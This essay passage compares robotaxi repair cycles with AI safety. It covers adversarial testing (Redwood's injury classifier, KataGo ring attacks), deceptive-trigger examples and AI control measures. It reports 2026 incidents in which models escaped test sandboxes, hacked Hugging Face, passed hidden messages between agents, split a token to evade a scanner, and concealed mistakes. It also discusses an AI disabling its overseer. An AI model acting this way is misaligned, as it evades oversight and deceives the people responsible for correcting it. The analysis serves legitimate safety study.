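Developers can check a simulator by comparing it with road data. In the Michigan study, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, while real drivers in the state crashed 3.00 times. The mix of crash types was also similar. Human drivers are useful for this check because they drive so much that their crash rates are known far more precisely than those of any test fleet.

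However, the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers made each mistake until the mix of crashes matched real data, so this tuning produced at least part of the agreement. The comparison also covers crashes of all kinds, which are about 300 times as common as deaths. It tests how the surrounding drivers behave, but not whether the tested car's cameras and laser sensors would detect them correctly.

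Tests on a real track can fill part of that gap. Liu and his co-authors ran a Tesla with Full Self-Driving through two of the skill tests at the Michigan track, and it passed both. They say this demonstrates that track testing is feasible. But no track could host enough runs to measure rare failures.

The wider evidence on how well simulators match reality is limited. Lambertenghi and co-authors reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Although 94 percent reported some validation or measurement, only 61 studies used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy and driving behavior. A single type can miss problems, because a simulated image can look realistic and still make the car brake later than a real image would.

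Another reply is to use generative simulators, which learn from recordings to create new traffic or sensor data. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that generated traffic, unlike a fixed list of scenarios, can reproduce the natural proportions of events that a crash rate depends on. It can also contain combinations that no engineer thought of. But a model trained on recordings must extrapolate to situations they leave out, so its rarest scenes are the least reliable.

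Li and colleagues argue that simulating billions of miles does not make a convincing case for safety unless the developer can say how those miles relate to real situations.

### Faster repair

Stress testing speeds up the repair loop but doesn't replace it. Someone still has to diagnose each failure, change the software and check the result, and the repair can fail in all the ways Waymo's did. The Michigan tests revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and its developers then fixed the problem. DriveFuzz's creators reported all 34 bugs they found, but developers had confirmed only 10 when the paper came out.

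Simulation makes the loop much safer and faster, because developers can find rare faults before they cause crashes on the road. Comparing Waymo's August 2025 release with the previous version could have exposed the school-bus regression, if the simulator included stopped school buses and counted passing one as a failure.

The reliability that simulation can add depends on how much of the failure rate the simulator can reproduce. If it can reproduce the faults behind 90 percent of a car's failures, finding and fixing all of those faults adds one nine of reliability, and at 99 percent the gain is two nines. The remaining faults will keep causing failures at the same rate as before, and developers will have to find them on the road or by some other method.

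## Adversarial white-box testing

In a simulation search, the developer changes the traffic and observes how the car responds. The developer can also use the car's code and its networks' weights to calculate which inputs will make the car fail. Engineers call this white-box testing, and it is adversarial when the goal is to cause a failure.

### Solving for a failure in code

Suppose a laser sensor reports the distance to an object in millimeters, as a whole number below 65,535, and uses 65,535 to mean that it detected nothing. The program discards every 65,535, then adds 1,250 to the remaining readings to get the distance from the rear axle. A later routine discards 65,535 again, in case one slipped through. If an object is exactly 64,285 millimeters from the sensor, the program adds 1,250 and gets 65,535, so the later routine discards a real object.

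A random test has about one chance in 65,000 of exposing this fault. A white-box tool can find it through symbolic execution, which treats the reading as an unknown, d, and follows it through the program to the condition d + 1,250 = 65,535. The tool solves the equation and runs a test with d = 64,285. If the fault occurred only when two sensors both gave that reading, random testing would take about 4 billion tries, while the tool would only have to solve a second equation.

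The tool's main limit is the number of routes through a program. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can create more than a billion routes, and the tool may have to examine many of them separately. Some conditions are also easy to check but practically impossible to solve, such as a requirement that the product of two input numbers equal a particular 600-digit number.

### Following the gradient in a network

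A neural network has few conditions of this kind to solve. The searcher can instead calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to its inputs rather than its weights. This gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each input.

Suppose a car brakes when 3a − 2b + 0.5c is above zero, where a, b and c are the brightnesses of three patches of the camera image. With a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the score is 0.8 and the car brakes. The gradient is (3, −2, 0.5), so the quickest way to lower the score is to darken the first and third patches and brighten the second. Changing each by 0.15 brings the score down to −0.025, and the car doesn't brake. Of the eight ways to move every patch up or down by 0.15, only this one stops the car from braking.

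The advantage of following the gradient over making random changes grows with the number of inputs, because random changes mostly cancel out. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, a change that follows the gradient moves the score 100 times as far as a typical random change of the same size. A network can therefore handle camera noise and still fail when someone designs a change to fool it.

In a real network the gradient differs from one image to the next, so the searcher takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The search can get stuck at an image where no small step makes the network's output worse, even when a failing image exists elsewhere. DeepXplore, the program that made a driving network steer into a guardrail by darkening the image, used gradients to search.

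### Training on what the search finds

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs on which the network fails, trains the network on them with the right answers, and searches again. This is fly-fix-fly, except that the failures are found by searching instead of by driving on the road. Nobody gets hurt, and a search might take minutes to find a failure that would occur in traffic once in 100 million miles. But the developer is still fixing failures one at a time, and each fix can be too narrow or cause a regression.

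The process converges only if the network can learn the right answer to everything the searcher tries without forgetting what it learned before. Otherwise the process may cycle, with the fix for one attack reopening an earlier one.

Even if the searcher stops finding failures, the developer can't tell whether none are left or the searcher is too weak to find them. The rule of three can't turn these results into a limit on the failure rate on the road, because it requires a random sample of ordinary driving. A thousand hours of searching without finding a failure only limits how often this searcher finds them.

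In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an example of how quickly a search for failures can run out of time. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a year of searching would find 23 failures, and a thousand computers searching for a year would find 33. Christiano expected that the real world would expose many kinds of failure that developers could not find, because it is far more complex than any training procedure.

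### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Christiano nevertheless thought developers might be able to build systems that never fail too badly. His hope rested on a distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it can't handle a situation, or an attacker exploits that weakness. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible, but that malign failures were less likely and perhaps avoidable.

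"Benign" describes the cause of a failure, not the damage it does. A car that kills someone because it misjudged the length of a bus has failed benignly in this sense. The robotaxi failures at school buses, closed lanes and utility poles were all benign too, so Christiano's optimism doesn't extend to them, though some of his techniques might help.

He proposed combining adversarial training, interpretability and verification. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's internal activity means. With this information, a searcher could look for failures more efficiently or change the activity directly. For example, it could switch on whatever represents fog in the network instead of generating a realistic image of a foggy street. The changes it could make would need a limit, because if it could also switch off whatever represents pedestrians, it could make any network fail and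 the developer would learn nothing.

Interpretability might also reveal a malign failure before anyone finds an input that triggers it. Christiano argues that training makes a network competent only in the parts that training exercises. To pursue the wrong goal competently, the network would have to use parts that are also active on ordinary training examples, so engineers could look for the problem there. This doesn't work for benign failures, which require no competence. If a network has never seen a trailer without lights, for example, an engineer may find nothing inside it that points to the failure.

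Verification would prove that no bad input exists, but it needs a specification. Christiano suggested using a slow model of human judgment as the specification and proving that a faster system always agrees with it. The slow model could spend an hour on an image that a car must classify in a fraction of a second. Someone would still have to show that the slow model recognizes every pedestrian. Current tools can also verify large networks only on tiny regions of inputs.

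Christiano also warned against using interpretability only to find more failures to fix. If developers train away every failure they find with their tools, they may be left with the ones their tools can't detect. He thought that unless developers were very confident in their methods, they should treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and rework the project, which is nearly the opposite of fly-fix-fly.

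### Describing a failure without producing it

An ordinary searcher has to produce the complete failing input, including every pixel. Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which lets the searcher describe a situation instead, such as "an officer waves traffic across a line of cones in heavy rain". Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which calls such descriptions pseudo-inputs.

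An overseer, such as a person working with AI systems, estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the system is to behave unacceptably if it does. The product of the two probabilities becomes a penalty in training. If the scene with the officer arises once in a million miles and the car would get it wrong one time in ten, the penalty corresponds to one failure per 10 million miles.

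Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. First, if the system can fail, the searcher must be able to find a description that easily exposes the failure. Second, it must still be fairly easy for a system to pass on every description. "A scene with an officer and cones" is a fair test, but "a scene in which the car hits somebody" breaks the second condition because every car fails it by definition.

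Hubinger illustrates the need for descriptions with a deceptive system that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when he wrote. The system can check the factors with one multiplication. A searcher can't produce them, with or without gradients, but it can still describe the input as "an input that contains the factors".

Nobody can run a system on a description, so the overseer has to predict the system's behavior from its internals. This requires very good interpretability tools. For most road scenes, a developer can avoid this problem by turning the description into a few thousand simulated scenes and running the system on them.

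### Redwood's injury classifier

The 99.997 percent reliability that Vance compared with human drivers came from an experiment in adversarial training. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research had a language model continue fan-fiction stories by one sentence, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury to any character. They chose injury as a stand-in for catastrophe because people can easily recognize an injury but can't formally define one.

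The language model proposed sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one described an injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2 percent and tried again. To improve the classifier, contractors wrote 1,492 examples meant to fool it, and another language model paraphrased them into 12,514 more. The contractors then produced 4,904 rewrites with a white-box tool. The tool used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score, and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the score.

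The table compares the classifier before and after training on all these examples. The times come from the final version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an injury that still got through | 0.003 percent | 0.002 percent |
| Time for a contractor to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find one with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

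Without the classifier, 2.4 percent of the sentences contained an injury. Filtering cut the failure rate by a factor of about 800, but nearly all of that reduction came from the strict threshold, before any adversarial training. The system rejected more than half of the proposed sentences, yet readers liked the results almost as much as unfiltered ones. A car could also reject every maneuver that looks slightly risky, as long as a safe one remained.

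The difference between 0.003 and 0.002 percent could easily be due to chance. In a test of about 100,000 sentences, both classifiers missed two injuries. Ziegler and colleagues judged that only one of the missed sentences clearly described an injury, and the others were ambiguous or indirect.

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack, but only by a factor of about two, or a third of a nine. It seems to have caused few regressions. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of its remaining faults had been there from the start.

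Four months after Redwood announced the results, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the team regretted giving a misleadingly positive impression of how much it had accomplished. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or eliminated flagrant failures. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury.

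The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples instead of learning to recognize injuries better. A carmaker could run into the same problem if a network learned to drive more carefully in scenes that looked simulated. Fewer failures in simulation would then be weak evidence that the car was safer on real roads.

Ziegler did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. The models were small, most of the contractors' examples were borderline cases, and the team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. He recommended training on the worst failures and updating the model much more often. He called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

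### Superhuman Go programs

The classifier might have failed because it was a small model that didn't understand stories well. Go programs are a better test, because the best are far stronger than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies but could not see its weights. This is called gray-box access, and it helps an attacker less than white-box access does.

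The attacker first learned to get KataGo to end the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and searched for another weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although its training took less than 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's. Amateurs could still beat the attacker, because it had learned little about Go except how to exploit this weakness.

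KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, then tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The table gives results for the ring attack and its variants, along with the amount of search KataGo or its replacement did before each move. For KataGo, 64 steps of search are enough to be superhuman.

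| Defense | Search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97 percent |
| Training on chosen positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 percent |
| Training on chosen positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42 percent |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78 percent |

The nine rounds are the closest match to fly-fix-fly. In each round, the researchers trained the program until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to find a new way to win. The program could usually still beat all the earlier attackers, so it wasn't cycling through the same weaknesses. But after nine repairs it still lost to a slightly different ring. Training the attacker took 26 percent as much computation as training the program.

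These results are evidence against the idea that one repair will remove a whole family of faults. A person sees all the rings as the same problem, and a novice can learn to defend against it. The program trained on many examples and still didn't learn the general rule. Tseng and his co-authors also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

The defenses made attacks harder. One new attacker, trained without access to the earlier rounds, won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took relatively little computation, since finding the attacks used 18 times as much as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if researchers could find attacks much faster or get the program to learn more from each one.

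### Larger models and more training

Larger models are only somewhat harder to attack. For image classifiers, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a formula in which making a model ten times larger lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That would reduce a 40 percent failure rate to 27 percent, far short of the tenfold reduction needed for another nine of reliability. The attacks were also mostly noise, masks and unusual pictures. Attacks found by searching for a particular model's weaknesses would probably succeed more often.

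Size alone improves robustness less reliably in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but needed more computation to get the same benefit from training. At every size, doubling computation helped attackers more than defenders, though the trends suggest that adversarial training of larger models might eventually reverse this. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that larger models take more resources to attack but are not necessarily more robust to the same degree.

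Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains, provided training has prepared the model to use the extra computation for security. A car can't compute for much longer, because it has to react in a fraction of a second.

Newer game experiments fit the results from Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two programs for a card game were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers trained only one such opponent per defense, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that programs that learned by playing themselves did not recover from a targeted attack, even with further training. However, the attacker could remove some of their legal moves, which is more power than an opponent normally has.

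FAR.AI was pessimistic before most of this work. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it wrote that it knew of no machine learning system for a nontrivial problem that had ever withstood a well-resourced attacker. It gave a 35 percent chance that nobody ever fixes this vulnerability, even by a standard that required only that attackers could not in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe.

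### Whether such failures matter in traffic

Many failures that an adversary can find will never happen on the road, because ordinary drivers aren't searching for flaws in a robotaxi's software. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an aimed change moves the score 100 times as far as typical random noise. Suppose the car fails only if the score moves at least 50 times as far as typical noise moves it. Random noise exceeds even six times the typical amount in a given direction only about once in a billion tries, so it will never cause this failure.

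Redwood's results also suggest that adversarial and ordinary failures don't overlap much. Contractors took twice as long to fool the final classifier, but its failure rate on ordinary sentences didn't measurably change. That rate was already too low to measure well, though, so an improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Unlike random noise, darkness, fog and low sun change thousands of pixels together in a coordinated way, and such a change may happen to cause a network to make an error. FAR.AI notes that some natural images are difficult for many different models. DeepXplore's darkened image matters more to a carmaker than an image with invisible pixel changes, because roads get dark every evening. A developer can make white-box search more relevant by limiting it to changes that weather, lighting and traffic can produce, and by ranking the failures it finds by how likely they are.

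This ranking also helps to avoid harmful repairs. Adversarial training can make a system worse on ordinary inputs. For example, FAR.AI reports that in 2022 an image classifier with a leading defense was 84 percent accurate on normal images, while the best undefended model reached 91 percent. By the earlier formula for regressions, fixing a failure that never happens in traffic can only make the car less safe.

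The calculation changes if people try to make cars fail. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the ring strategy without a computer's help. Similarly, someone might discover a marking that makes a car ignore a stop sign. Other people could copy the marking, and it would work on every car with the same software. The failure rate would then depend on how many people wanted to cause crashes, which a developer can't estimate from millions of miles in which nobody tried.

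## Whether the lesson carries over to AI whose failures cannot be undone

Fixing failures one at a time can improve a robotaxi because society survives each crash, somebody usually notices it, the conditions that caused it recur, and the car doesn't hide its faults. Some AI safety researchers doubt that all four conditions will hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They worry mainly about misalignment, in which a capable system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.

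### What makes repair possible on the road

A fatal robotaxi crash leaves the company, its engineers and its regulators in place to prevent the next one. Nearly all of today's AI failures also leave people able to fix the system that failed. But nobody could repair an AI system powerful enough to stop people from switching it off or changing it.

A low rate is not enough for a failure that cannot be undone, because it must not happen even once. Suppose some kind of robotaxi failure could end civilization. Waymo's fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, would have a 95 percent chance of getting through a year without one only if the rate were below one per 4 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 12 billion miles without such a failure, and a fleet with exactly that rate would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one during the test.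 Developers therefore need evidence that the rate is low enough without waiting to see whether the failure happens.

A break-in by software can be harder to notice than a car crash because it may leave no damage. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes how the models used an internal software package service to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that should have been separate. OpenAI began its security response on July 5, the day after the package service became unstable and stopped working.

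Monitoring has since improved. On September 20 another research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes, though staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computation as running the monitored models.

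Conditions also repeat less reliably for AI than for cars. Utility poles hardly change from year to year, so a fix that stops a car from hitting them stays useful. AI developers keep building more capable models and giving them new kinds of work, and a stronger model can fail in ways that a weaker one could not.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly harmless failure that could not be completely undone. The company told a model to post its results on a benchmark only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

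Unlike the software that assumed every bus was 40 feet long, language models can hide their mistakes from engineers, and some have done so. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that one unreleased model, when summarizing earlier work, added instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. During the training of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing historical data.

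OpenAI found these cases, but nobody can count the cases in which the concealment worked. The mathematics of repair depends on the assumption that a fault causes failures at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. Watched testing cannot expose a fault that causes failures only when nobody is watching, because its measured failure rate is zero.

### Engineering for a first use that has to work

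In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, who has worked on AI safety since 2021, considers what engineers in other fields do when they can't repair a failure. He was previously a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says he isn't really an expert on such projects, but he saw how his colleagues worked.

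They first established exactly what the device had to do and what temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it would face. A sensor, for example, might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. Then they built models that calculated the performance of the whole device from the properties of its components, including the chance that a component would break.

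The engineers compared these models with simulations and laboratory tests, which they designed to produce many measurements, not just a pass or fail. If a part survives a vibration test but shakes 20 percent more than the model predicted, the engineers learn that the model leaves something out. The probe's sensor worked the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, although nobody could have tested it there beforehand.

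With a good model, a few tests are much more informative than a count of failures. An engineer whose calculations have matched hundreds of measurements has reason to trust them in conditions no test has reproduced.

Byrnes then imagines an AGI whose owner wants it to make $250 billion by founding and running a company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have written Bezos a specification in 1994, because the cloud computing business that Amazon later built didn't exist yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of. Its developers could not say in advance what situations it would face, let alone what it should do in each one.

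The first time AI systems act on their own around the world with an opportunity to entrench their power irreversibly, they have to make acceptable decisions. Byrnes thinks high-reliability engineering is the minimum for having any chance of this, but that nobody knows how to apply it. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation instead of its actions.

A pedestrian detector has no adequate specification either, but its developer can fall back on statistics from the road, which isn't possible when a failure is irreversible. The argument does depend on someone giving AI systems an opportunity to do irreversible harm, and companies could refuse. Byrnes expects companies to give them that opportunity, because a system that can found and run companies without help would be worth an enormous amount of money.

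### Hundreds of pages of specification

Byrnes is replying to Joshua Achiam, whom he describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam wrote in 2021 that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He counts himself among those who worry that AI threatens humanity's existence, but he called their wholesale rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he complained that almost nobody working on AGI was willing to "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviors and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

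AI companies now do something like this. One reader of Byrnes's post explained that much of the safety work on systems such as ChatGPT is writing a giant specification of how the model should respond to requests for a bioweapon, medical advice or an opinion on whether it is conscious. The specification grows as models become more capable. Another reader thought current models were relatively easy to align this way. OpenAI publishes its version, the Model Spec, and invites public comment.

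These documents resemble a carmaker's catalogue of driving scenarios more than the specification of a verified kernel. Developers can use them to write tests and notice omissions, but no tool can prove that a language model follows a rule about medical advice.

Byrnes argues that a longer list of prohibitions wouldn't help. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, and for an AI that obeys their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. OpenAI saw a small version of the loophole problem when a security scanner blocked a model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

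But Byrnes's dilemma leaves out a system that is trying to do what people want but doesn't know what that is. Even a model that isn't looking for loopholes might need many pages of instructions to learn when a doctor would want it to withhold advice. A long specification can therefore prevent many of the failures Christiano called benign, but do much less about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

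A third reader proposed specifying only the outcomes to avoid, as in the accident-prevention methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers can treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state the design must prevent, without specifying everything else the device does. The rule for a safe following distance is similar, since it doesn't specify where the car should go.

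Byrnes answers a similar proposal by saying that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably obey "don't break the law" either. The lightning rule works because an engineer can easily check whether the device is outdoors. Some rules for AI are nearly as easy to check, such as keeping a model off the internet during training. A rule against manipulating people is much harder to check, because someone has to decide which of a system's many persuasive sentences count as manipulation.

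### Trial and error in small steps

Byrnes would have less to worry about if developers could test each AI system in nearly the conditions where it would be used, fix what went wrong, and move on to a slightly more capable one. Each failure along the way would then do little damage, even if the final system was very powerful.

OpenAI takes roughly this view in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It adds that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

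Byrnes replies that gradual progress doesn't remove distribution shift, a systematic difference between the conditions of testing and those of use. He imagines millions of very fast AIs that learn continually, coordinate with each other and invent new technologies, and he argues that no safe test environment would reproduce the world they create. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by setting off one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, and so on. Even if every smaller explosion were safe, the full-yield one might still ignite the atmosphere.

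The comparison holds for a developer who checks only whether each system caused a disaster. But physicists could also measure temperatures in the small explosions and compare them with a theory of when air ignites. Gradual progress would likewise help much more if developers could measure something in today's systems that predicts what stronger ones will do.

Other readers suggested narrowing the problem. One wanted to start with limited tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometers an hour. The car could be 99.99 percent reliable there and still fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. He distinguished reliability in familiar conditions from robustness to new ones, and noted that after years of work, nobody had built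 a language model that resists every attempt to persuade it to break its rules.

Reliable components would still help where conditions stay familiar. But a reader who had worked on large cloud systems took a less optimistic view than Karpathy's "march of nines". The reader warned that after about three nines (99.9% reliability), each further improvement costs far more than the last and means leaving out features and making changes slowly.

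Another reader pointed out that a data center would run many AI systems, which could check each other. As with redundant sensors in a car, this helps much less if they all make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might. OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages across separate environments, so a developer can't assume that separating systems will keep them independent.

### Whether there will be a warning

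In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Paul Christiano was more hopeful about learning from weaker systems. Alfour thought that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, offers poor feedback because its central ideas are too abstract to measure. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail once AI systems interact with the world. For example, researchers use interpretability tools to look for a system's knowledge inside its network, but a system with internet access could keep notes elsewhere.

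Christiano answered that researchers can study many of the dangerous problems in advance. In reward hacking, a system earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers can produce this in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy reduces it. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. If that turns out to be a real problem, Christiano thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it the same way.

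He also thought developers could test their methods on models that are not yet dangerous. For instance, if a safety plan requires understanding a network's internals, they can check whether they understand the internals of today's networks. Since any method might stop working later, he suggested choosing methods that have no particular reason to fail just as failure becomes catastrophic. This partly answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, though a developer may not recognize in advance that a method has such a reason to fail.

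Christiano described how an AI might disable its overseer without earlier failed attempts to serve as a warning. The overseer catches and corrects the AI when it cheats, so the AI learns to behave. Once it is capable enough to disable the overseer, it does so. Christiano thought that seeing this in a laboratory would persuade companies to slow down. Alfour doubted that it would, and he expected no attempt in the real world until an AI judged that it had enough power to succeed.

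Events in 2026 partly support Christiano. Models broke into another company's systems without doing irreversible damage to society, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞. That summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

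These pauses add up to less than a month, although OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold in August. Christiano had guessed that significant but fairly subtle signs of danger would delay AI development by three to six months, or possibly by one to two years in his more pessimistic scenarios. The incidents also don't test Alfour's main fear, because the models did not appear to wait until they could win.

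### Misalignment as a kind of bug

In 2026 Yoav Hollander, who helped originate coverage-driven verification, argued that developers can treat much misalignment the way they treat bugs in a self-driving car. He described a range of cases for a future medical AI, from one where its developers reward the wrong thing and the system doesn't know its behavior is bad to one where it knows and hides what it is doing.

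Hollander thinks most of the failures people see today are like bugs. Developers can find them by systematically varying the test situations, and can often fix them by improving the specification. He is much less confident about strategic deception, in which a system adapts its behavior to the tests, and he acknowledges that such deception may account for most of the risk.

When testers stop finding new bugs in a car, either the remaining risk is small or the tests miss some kinds of failure. A capable AI might also have learned to recognize the tests. Hollander argues that fixing ordinary bugs still helps, because it rules out simpler explanations for strange behavior.

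He also suggests saving earlier versions of a model and testing each in pairs of situations that differ only in signs of whether anyone is watching. Suppose the earliest version breaks a rule equally often in both situations, a later one breaks it 2 percent more often when apparently unwatched, and the next 5 percent more often. Developers would then have evidence that the system was learning to hide its rule-breaking before it became good at it.

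This works only if deception develops gradually during training and the early versions can't recognize the experiment. Hollander concedes that a system might instead work out how to deceive people by reasoning during a task. One reader objected that, for a sufficiently capable AI, the only difference that matters between a test and real use is whether it is being tested, and no test can remove that difference. Hollander replied that a system has to use many clues to infer whether it is being tested. Developers can measure how well it distinguishes test data from real use, and make the two harder to tell apart.

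### Repairs, barriers and safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI responded to the failures of its long-running model with a repair cycle much like Waymo's. It paused employees' access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step in splitting a login token can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

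This is fly-fix-fly with a staged release and a regression suite. It is better than waiting for public failures because the model had only limited use inside the company. But replaying old incidents doesn't test for new ones. In August OpenAI tightened its barriers after the Hugging Face break-in, and in September another model got past them by a different route, much as Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after a recall. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

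OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without internet access and can cut off their output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Output also stops if the system that carries out these orders becomes unavailable.

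Like the simple monitor that overrides a car's complicated planner, these barriers can work without anyone understanding why the model misbehaved. But 35 seconds can be a long time for software, and the order depends on someone or something noticing the problem. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring once employees start using a model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code. The methods that are hardest to verify therefore become more important as the model gains access.

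OpenAI also stress-tests its research environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of it. It uses white-box methods too, though here to catch failures in progress. Some of its monitors inspect a model's internal activity while the model produces each piece of text.

Safety cases could bring this evidence together, as they do at Waymo. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists their parts as objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the case holds. At the time, a developer could argue that its model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI can no longer argue this about hacking, because it decided in August that its Astra models may have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company now has to show that its safeguards work or that the models won't use that ability to do harm.

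In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before each new stage, and it had delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because it had not yet met its own standards for them. That month it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

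OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. This reason is close to Byrnes's point about distribution shift. A safety case for an isolated model can rely largely on tests of the barriers around it, but those tests provide little evidence about what the model would do without the barriers.
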